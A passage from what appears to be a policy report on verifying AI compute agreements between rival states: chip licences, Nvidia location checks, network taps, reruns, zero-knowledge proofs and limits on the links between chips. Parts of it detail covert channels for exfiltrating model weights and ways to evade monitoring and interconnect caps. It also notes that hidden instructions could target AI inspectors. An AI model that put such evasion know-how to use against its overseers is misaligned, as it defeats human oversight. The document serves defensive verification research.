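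In a version by the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would take nine and a half months instead of three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The amount of computing each licence allows matters just as much. If each licence covers a month of normal use, 10,000 chips that disappear just after renewal can still perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. Keeping them below that ceiling would require licences that cover no more than about three days of normal use. The authority would then have to renew the licence of every chip in the country more than a hundred times a year, and a week-long breakdown at its office would idle all the chips.

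Governments have to trust whoever issues the licences not to withhold them in a dispute, and few would let a rival shut down their data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require approval from several governments, though no one has worked out such a system in detail. A firmware version might run on some chips already installed, but an owner able to load altered firmware could bypass it. Versions that are harder to bypass need new circuits in the chip.

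### How ready each method is

The taxonomy rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms have no clear route to implementation. Where assessments in the literature differed, the taxonomy uses the lower rating.

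| Method | Rating | Usable on installed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Currently deployable | Yes |
| Chip register | Near-term | Yes, after a baseline count |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Yes, if the chip supports attestation |
| Location checks with strong protection in hardware | Requires R&D | No |
| Attestation with commercial features | Near-term | Yes, on the H100 and some others |
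| Attestation that can withstand a state | Requires R&D | No |
| Secure counting of operations | Requires R&D | No; existing counters are weaker |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Not securely |

Disabling chips remotely is also listed as "speculative" on political grounds, because of objections to giving anyone that power. Verifiers could soon have methods to establish which chips exist and roughly where they are, but methods to show what the chips are doing, or to stop them, still need years of work.

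### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The "near-term" rating is out of date for location checks on cooperative customers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, the feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than earlier generations, while Nvidia studied options for the older ones.

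CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that Nvidia gives every data-centre chip a digital certificate during manufacture. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software gathers readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to the company's attestation server. It can also show operators how busy their chips are. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs noted that the software cannot disable the chips and doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to install it.

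Nvidia has since removed that choice for some customers. In early November 2026, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reported that South-East Asian cloud companies had to enrol their chips to become official partners, who get preferential access to supply. By 1 December, Nvidia had announced a requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) anywhere outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the requirement is meant to let BIS, the American export-control agency, audit the chips' identities and locations.

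TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. This deployment amounts to only about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

It is less clear who sees the data. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reported that the tool did not by default require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, whereas CafeF describes signed readings going to an Nvidia server. Either way, the system depends on a company checking its own customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over chip exports, denies wrongdoing. A rival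 government would want independent evidence for such a count.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

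The Chip Security Act would allow methods other than tracking by signal delay. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware or hardware, or it can be periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a customer might have time to prepare. The bill also states that it does not require kill switches or geofencing (restricting a chip to a permitted area), according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it.

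The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the basic method works, but it doesn't show how well the method would withstand a determined state.

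The bill's prospects improved sharply in December 2026, when House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the text had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

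If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, the Commerce Department would have to impose the requirement by December 2027. The requirement would apply only to chips exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries, so it would exempt chips that stay in American data centres and chips China makes for itself. An agreement between the United States and China would need to cover both groups of chips.

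Location checks also don't address customers who rent chips remotely from abroad. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, raises this problem and argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale. Nvidia's deployment weakens the argument about feasibility but doesn't solve the problem of remote users.

### Whether rivals can trust each other's silicon

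Chips that report on themselves can send the verifier signed messages every hour, while inspectors might come once a month. The verifier can learn a chip's identity and approximate location without entering a military site or seeing the room the chip is in. It can then send inspectors where reports are missing or inconsistent.

All of this depends on the chip doing what its maker claims. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya argues that rival states cannot establish this for complex chips and should largely stop trying. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in which to hide a function. Researchers have shown that someone can plant one during manufacture by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is very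 unlikely to reveal it.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust to verify treaties, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Publishing a chip's design would not be enough, because the inspected party and the verifier would also have to know that the factory had built that design and nothing else.

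Whether China runs American-designed chips or its own, one side would have doubts about them. If the chips are American-designed, China has to consider whether they contain a hidden way to leak data or shut down. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, Republic World reports, and Nvidia denies having any. If the chips are Chinese, the United States has to consider whether they can switch to a mode that under-reports their work.

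*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets a lower standard. A state with specialised laboratories can break into a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find the traces. In that view, hardware only needs to make tampering detectable, as seals do in nuclear inspections. This is a reasonable answer to attacks on finished chips, but it does not work against a change made during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run and leave every chip looking the same. The taxonomy itself calls this the more serious threat from states.

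The objection is weaker for reports of a chip's identity and location, because inspectors can check these in person on a random sample, as they do with declarations. They cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it performed 10²¹ operations last month or twice that number. They can roughly check the reported count against the power bill, but a hidden function that altered the count by a few percent would probably escape notice.

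Cankaya accepts seals and signing keys as extra layers of protection, as long as nothing depends on them alone. Registers and location checks fit that role because inspections can expose false entries. He would rely on network taps outside the chips for evidence of what they computed. Each side would check the results on processors it trusts, and both would have to trust only simple optical components, such as fibre splitters, that they can examine under a microscope.

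## Remote auditing of what the chips computed

Chip counts do not show what the chips computed, and a rival government may not trust the chips' own logs. Cankaya's working draft of June 2026 instead describes using network taps to record everything that passes between the chips and the outside world. Computers that each side trusts later repeat a random sample of the work to check whether it accounts for the recorded traffic.

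Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every run of a model. He doubts that totals, such as the FLOP used in training, would expose a state that secretly used an approved model for a banned purpose. An agreement that only caps training needs less detail, but the verifier still has to account for customer requests, because a state could disguise a training run as ordinary requests.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

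Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and the request goes to a monitored data centre. Its chips are in groups of a few hundred, and each group can exchange data with the outside only through a network tap.

1. The request enters through the tap. The model writes its translation in tokens (words or fragments of words), which leave through the same tap, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and maintenance commands.
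2. The tap makes no attempt to sort this stream. It cuts the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre, and a splitter in the fibre gives the inspected party an identical copy. Both sides store the hashes with the time they received them.
4. The inspected party keeps the original data, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request.
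5. Later, perhaps the next day or the next year, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its picks into a sealed evaluation environment, a few isolated racks inside the same data centre.
6. The inspected party supplies the data behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the work. Each side's computer checks that the data match the hashes, runs the model again on the same letter, and compares the result with the recorded translation.
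7. The computers also check that the model was an approved one and that the agreement allows this kind of work. If they reach the same verdict, it leaves the environment and both sides see it.

If everything is in order, the verdict can consist of just the challenged hashes. Otherwise, it can consist of the hashes of the suspicious data, which the verifier can use to locate the problem without learning what the data contain.

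A single hash can cover output from more than one request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of a hash that covers 150 packets, each carrying one token. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the inspected party has to supply both requests.

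A check can fail in three ways. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the inspected party fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different translation, the declared settings may be false, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the chips may have been doing something else. If the two sides' computers produce different results, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. The agreement must specify who judges the result.

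Checking a model against an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether a text served a banned influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, too many for people to read, so he would have AI systems read them inside the sealed environment. Scher and Thiergart expected AI systems that can examine sensitive data and release only a harmless result to take one to four years to develop. They warned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy. The text being inspected could also contain hidden instructions to the AI inspector, which would have to be robust enough to ignore them.

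### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The verifier supplies the network tap because it would not trust one built by the inspected party. This means that a foreign device reads all of the inspected party's traffic. To protect the inspected party, a splitter on the tap's only exit gives it a copy of everything the tap sends. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together. The inspected party can then compute the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

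The light could still carry a second message, for example in small variations in timing or wavelength. Cankaya therefore proposes that the inspected party receive the signal electronically and send it on with its own laser, at times it chooses. The inspected party could then change a hash before forwarding it, so a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

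The sealed environment works similarly. Cankaya recommends at least three computers with different hardware and software: one that the inspected party trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. All three receive the same inputs over one-way links, and their outputs must match before anything leaves. A hidden flaw in one machine will cause a disagreement unless the other two have the same flaw.

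A computer simple enough to check thoroughly is too slow to rerun a large AI model. Each side would therefore pair a small, simple computer with ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust. The small computer gives the AI chips the inputs but not the answer that the inspected party recorded, so a rigged chip can match that answer only by doing the calculation.

Only hashes and verdicts leave the building. Confidential data stay inside, even if encrypted. The verifier can't work backwards from a hash to the data, but it could guess the data and check whether the hashes match. If each hash covered one token, it could find the token by hashing all 200,000 or so in a typical model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could, within a month, recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in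 each packet or hashing many packets together.

The verifier's computer could also leak one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, by failing on purpose, because the verifier would notice that no verdict had arrived. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate, and the limit would have to be very low because the computer handles model parameters and customers' data, where even a few leaked bits could matter.

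CIVET, a nuclear arms control system that Cankaya cites, is a small-scale precedent. It analyses radiation readings from warheads and shows inspectors only whether the object passes. An AI workload is much harder to check than a radiation reading, so the machines that check it are harder to secure.

The scheme still depends on guards, cameras and random inspections like those described earlier to ensure that no cable bypasses a tap. Sensors also monitor the servers for suspicious radio and sound signals.

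### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into many pieces and add them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests they are handling at once.

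These rounding differences are usually too small to matter. Occasionally, two candidate tokens are almost equally likely and a rounding difference changes which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that one, so the rerun may produce a different translation even though nobody cheated. Training has the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, presented in 2024, reported that two models trained on different types of chip can end up with different parameters, even with the same data order and random seed. An auditor therefore cannot simply compare the two models.

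The verifier can deal with this by tolerating small differences. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a test that does this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, to catch an attacker who smuggles out a model's parameters by hiding them in its answers. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the verifier needs the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Rinberg and colleagues explain that inference is nearly deterministic given the seed, which leaves little room for hidden information.

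The output can still carry a small amount of hidden information, because whenever several tokens would pass the test, the choice among them can encode part of a message. For one open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that the test left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden messages, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this is about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for an unchecked choice among the model's 151,936 tokens.

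That is still a lot for a large data centre. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden capacity is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second,

or 40 megabits per second. A model that takes up one terabyte could leave in 2.3 days. Without the check, it could leave in 20 minutes. Both figures assume that the data centre is running at full capacity and that the cheat controls every answer.

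The alternative is to control the arithmetic so that the rerun matches exactly. Cankaya would require the inspected party to record:

- the type of chip;
- the exact model parameters, in the number format used;
- how the model was split across chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests the chips processed together, at every step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. A computer with this record can add the numbers in the original order, either on the same type of chip or in software that imitates it. Cankaya has demonstrated such software on a 4-billion-parameter model but has not optimised it for speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes the arithmetic of its V4 model repeatable in commercial use, supposedly with little loss of speed.

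Exact reruns would close the 40-megabit channel, but they require the inspected party to run its chips repeatably and keep complete records. Allowing small differences between the rerun and the original results is easier to introduce but gives weaker assurance.

### How much could still get out

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes measuring this leftover capacity. The verifier limits how much information unexplained by permitted work can leave the data centre, rather than trying to prove directly that no forbidden work took place.

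If a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a token with probability *p*, the token conveys −log₂ *p* bits that the prediction did not already contain. A token predicted with 50% probability leaves one bit unexplained, while one predicted with 99% probability leaves 0.014. Under the proposal, the inspected party can rerun the computation in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can rerun it in an enclosure that the inspected party controls, or the inspected party can supply a mathematical proof.

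Senders can also hide messages outside the text, in packet header fields that they can choose, such as the port number. An outside customer who chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. Choices made inside the data centre can carry messages out in the same way.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device that overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. So that neither side can choose the random numbers, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

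Their estimates for the remaining channels differ enormously. The last column is the time a cheat would need to move a one-terabyte model.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Countermeasure | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among tolerated tokens | 40 megabits per second | Exact reruns | 2.3 days |
| Varying the number of packets in each hundredth of a second | About 2 kilobits per second on one link | A fixed number of packets | Over 130 years |
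| Faking hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Checking for unusual failure rates | About 18 million years |

A cheat could also send hidden data by varying the order in which packets from different connections leave. This could carry far more data than varying the number of packets, so the gateway has to impose a fixed order as well.

The gateway covers only the cables. Chips can also send signals by radio, through the power lines or through heat. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could realistically keep these channels below a kilobit per second, but not reduce them to zero. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out. But that rate is enough for about 20 words of plain text a second, so a secret model could stay in the data centre and keep sending out answers.

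To rule that out, the verifier must also check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues describe three ways the inspected party could inflate the declared jobs. It could claim to have run a job more often than it did, declare a job whose answers it can predict with little computation, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. They consider the last of these the hardest to deal with.

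Physical checks might expose the spare capacity. The verifier could fill the chips' memory with random data and immediately demand randomly chosen pieces of it back. If a secret model were taking up space, some pieces would be missing or late. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. As far as is known, nobody has shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

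Auditors can also use power readings as evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that is consistent with a given reading. It is still an open question how tight that limit is if the operator tries to deceive the sensors.

### What the taps cost, and why internal links are harder

The links between a data centre and the outside world carry surprisingly little data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates that 256 chips of the H100 generation running at full speed would generate about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in about 250 bytes of packaging, so the group would send 0.77 gigabits per second, which one cheap network card could easily handle. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second.

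To be safe, Cankaya budgets for a hundred times that amount. The taps would need about 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, and 150 FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000.

xAI's Colossus 1, the data centre he uses for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion upfront, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to that.

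That figure covers only the tap hardware, and storage would probably cost more. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a data centre with 100,000 chips sends out 1,260 petabytes of data a year, and the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the data centre's cost and expect more efficient packaging to reduce the volume greatly. Guards, inspections and the sealed environment would cost extra.

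External taps suit inference, where a few hundred chips can serve customers independently of the rest. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so the verifier has to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the links inside it.

Internal links connect the chips either to storage or to one another. Taps on the storage links would show which models the chips load, which training data they read and when they save a copy of a model. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total cost. Tapping the optical links between chips would cost 0.2–1.5%.

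The main difficulties with tapping the links between chips are data volume and delay, not cost. The links carry too much data for anyone to store, so the taps could only take random samples. A delay of a few milliseconds, which customers would not notice in their answers, would leave chips idle while they waited for one another's results. A passive splitter adds no delay, but it diverts some of the light, and engineers do not yet know whether enough would remain on these links without amplification.

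Copper cables, which connect chips within a rack, are harder still to tap because nothing can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. The tap has to read the signal and send it on, or the maker of the network switch has to build in a way of copying it. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could start. Copper-connected groups are also growing. Current Nvidia racks have 72 chips, and groups of 576 are planned. Google's groups can exceed 9,000 chips, so if the verifier taps only the links between groups, an entire frontier training run could finish without sending any data through a tap.

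### Proving that a training run followed the rules

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspected party could prove, for example, that a certain answer came from an approved model, without showing anyone the model. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical, because the verifier's computers would then never handle confidential data.

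Zero-knowledge proofs may already be usable for checking a sample of inference requests. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs per chip per day. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 data centre chips in which 100 are set aside to produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. By the sampling formula used for counting chips, a day without a failed proof gives 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as much computation.

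The fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day, so even at this percentage, almost five million forbidden requests a day could go unnoticed. If all requests needed the same amount of computation, these would occupy about 56 chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 56 H100s would need about 17 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the remaining gap matters more for forbidden uses of a model than for training a new one.

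Proving training is much harder. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. These methods would also reveal the model's architecture. Their own design, published in June 2026, aims for an overhead of 2–10% by having the chips do the training normally and proving only samples of the work:

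1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial parameters.
2. The verifier picks random items from the dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
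4. The verifier picks a step and some random numbers within it. The developer reruns the step from saved parameters and proves that those numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.
5. Each proof also updates a running total of the FLOP used. If the total passes the declared limit, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

The last step would build a compute threshold into the proof. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place. Sampling 4,605 numbers from a calculation would leave about one chance in 10²⁰ of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the calculation's numbers.

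The claimed overhead is for a $100 million training run of a 405-billion-parameter model, and it has three parts:

| Cause | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Results for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent parameters | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

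The estimate for the largest item is thus extrapolated from eight chips to a run that would use thousands. Large runs often split single layers across the chips in a server, and the existing settings that make results repeatable then reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss. They estimate that proving one training step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours, but they expect proofs to add a fraction of a percent to the budget because the verifier would sample only a few steps.

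A greater uncertainty is whether the central proof is possible in practice. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the parameters, for a complete language model in the number format that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rank this as the riskiest of thirteen open problems and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

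The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It therefore could not verify the training of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that was near the frontier in 2025. The 2–10% figure is still a design target, and its designers expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, provided that researchers in several fields coordinate their work.

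### What exists so far

Nobody is known to have built the complete system. Cankaya uses components already on sale so that governments could deploy the equipment in weeks or months, but these components have not yet been used together against a hostile state.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Network taps and fibre splitters | On sale; the German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record trading traffic |
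| Device that cleans packet headers and timing | Working version built from a programmable switch, for an owner who trusts it |
| Secure Gateway Device for two distrustful parties | Design and a Python simulation |
| Reruns with a tolerance | Tested on existing language models |
| Exact reruns of inference | Proof of concept on a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Sealed environment with each side's own computers | On paper, with simpler nuclear precedents |
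| Bounding unexplained output | On paper, with a sketch of a plan for a prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working software for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a full training run | On paper |

The simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical external link carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect hardware to close the gap, because other devices already clean traffic at that speed. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server to answer requests, one gateway and one server to check the results. This would test the electronics, but engineers would learn little from it about securing a large building against its owners.

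### When cheating stops paying

Cankaya does not try to make cheating impossible. He assumes a government that would like to cheat but cannot afford to get caught, a model that he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a government has no reason to cheat if

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost 20 times the gain, a detection chance above 5% is enough. If it would cost only twice the gain, the chance has to exceed 50%.

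Random sampling works well against this kind of opponent because one detected violation is enough to expose it. If each violation has a 3% chance of discovery, a government that commits 100 of them has a 95% chance of being caught at least once. The verifier can also re-examine old records years later with better software, which raises the chance of discovery. However, discovering a violation years later does not undo the training of a dangerous model, so the verifier also has to sample often.

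The condition can still fail if a government expects a secret model to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. The gain may then exceed any penalty they could impose, so the government would not be deterred even if detection were certain. A government can also build a replica of the monitoring system, practise in secret and use only the attacks that work reliably. In response, Cankaya proposes adding independent layers of detection, so that an attack has to defeat all of them at once, every time.

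The consequences of being caught also depend on whether anyone believes the accusation. Chips occasionally make errors without reporting them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have one to ten such errors an hour. Tolerant reruns also produce false alarms. With 11,000 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check, an honest operator would fail about one check a day.

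A cheat can blame such mismatches on faulty hardware if the parties routinely accept that excuse, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the rate of innocent mismatches before the system goes into service. They would also agree on a sequence of further disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

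## Switching chips off and limiting the links between them

Auditing workloads requires equipment that nobody is known to have assembled, but a verifier could use two simpler controls. It could switch chips off and check that they stay off. It could also limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, so that the chips could still run models that answer customers' questions but would be very hard to use together to train a large one. Neither control requires the verifier to see what the chips are calculating.

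### Checking that chips are off

A chip without power cannot compute, and it is hard to hide that a large data centre is running. According to the online post *notes on software based compute usage verification*, inspectors can visit a large site and check whether it is using a huge amount of power and cooling.

Hidden chips that are running are much easier to detect from power readings at an idle site than at a working one. A thousand H100s draw 1.3 megawatts, which barely changes the load of a large working data centre but would stand out in a building that should need little more than lighting and security equipment.

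Even a modest power allowance for other equipment leaves some room to cheat. If a site is allowed one megawatt for offices and ordinary servers, its owner could instead use all of it to run about 770 H100s, which would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. Separate meters for each room would reduce how much power the owner could divert, but they would have to cover backup generators and batteries as well as the grid connection.

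Meters and location checks cannot detect the removal of a chip that is switched off, so inspectors also have to watch the owner disconnect the racks, and then seal the racks and install cameras. The owner keeps the chips and can restart them if the agreement ends, which makes a shutdown easier to accept than destruction.

### Why training needs faster links

In a typical large training run, many copies of the model work on different data. After each step they exchange updates so that they all keep the same parameters. In inference, each copy answers questions without communicating with the others.

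Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and, in each training step, chips exchange a two-byte update for each parameter, or 200 GB in total. According to Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the high-speed cables between racks carry about 400 GB per second, so the exchange takes half a second. If inspectors have those cables removed and leave only a connection of 100 MB per second, the exchange takes 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If the calculations in each step take ten seconds, training becomes about 200 times slower.

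At four bytes per generated word, the slower connection could carry 25 million words a second, far more than a rack of chips can generate.

This example assumes that each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, that the copies exchange full updates after every step, and that the chips wait during the exchange. A violator would try to change all three conditions.

The verifier can set the cap well below 100 MB per second, but how far below is disputed. Clymer uses Google's published usage and an estimate of its chips to calculate that a rack equivalent to 100 H100s receives about 20 KB of text per second, and he suggests a cap of 100 KB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 chips running a large model at high speed needs about 1.4 MB per second. Clymer's figure is an average over a whole company,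 while theirs is closer to a peak. His cap would limit a group running at that speed to about 7% of its output.

### Tests on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link. A program on each server reported how much data crossed the link while the chips trained models or generated text, images and video.

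| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models, one with 8 billion parameters | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Bursts of up to 700 KB per second |
| Generating short videos | Less than for images |

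A proposed cap of 1 MB per second would leave all three kinds of inference running. Image generation came close to that cap at only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service would need a higher limit.

Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing short exceptions or sending the model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the agreement permits it.

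These measurements show how much data each workload uses without a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a 1 MB cap would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they do not report how much an enforced cap slowed training or inference. They mention a 2026 prototype by the engineering company Amodo that limits the data rate of each tray, the unit in a rack that holds a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network devices with their own processors. They regard its success as further evidence that a cap is workable, but they give no test results from it.

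Their own monitor would not stop a determined cheat, because it runs on the owner's computers and is, in their words, "trivially spoofable". It also takes readings only every 15 seconds, so an operator could exchange data between them. A second alert, triggered when more than 2 GB is exchanged in an hour, is meant to catch that.

### How a violator could train under a cap

The training run that exchanged data every 500 steps was an attempt to evade the cap. It used a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the remaining bursts were easy to spot.

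Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only the basic version of DiLoCo. Clymer cites research suggesting that developers can also compress the updates about a hundredfold with little loss of quality. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that would shrink an exchange from 16 GB to 160 MB. The operator could send this in under three minutes without exceeding 1 MB per second, and repeat it ten times an hour without setting off the hourly alert.

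The same two techniques greatly reduce how much a cap slows the training of the 100-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many times longer training would take, still assuming ten seconds of calculation per step and no calculation during exchanges.

| Cap for each group | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 200 times | 1.4 times | No noticeable difference |
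| 1 MB per second | 20,000 times | 41 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 KB per second | 200,000 times | 400 times | 5 times |

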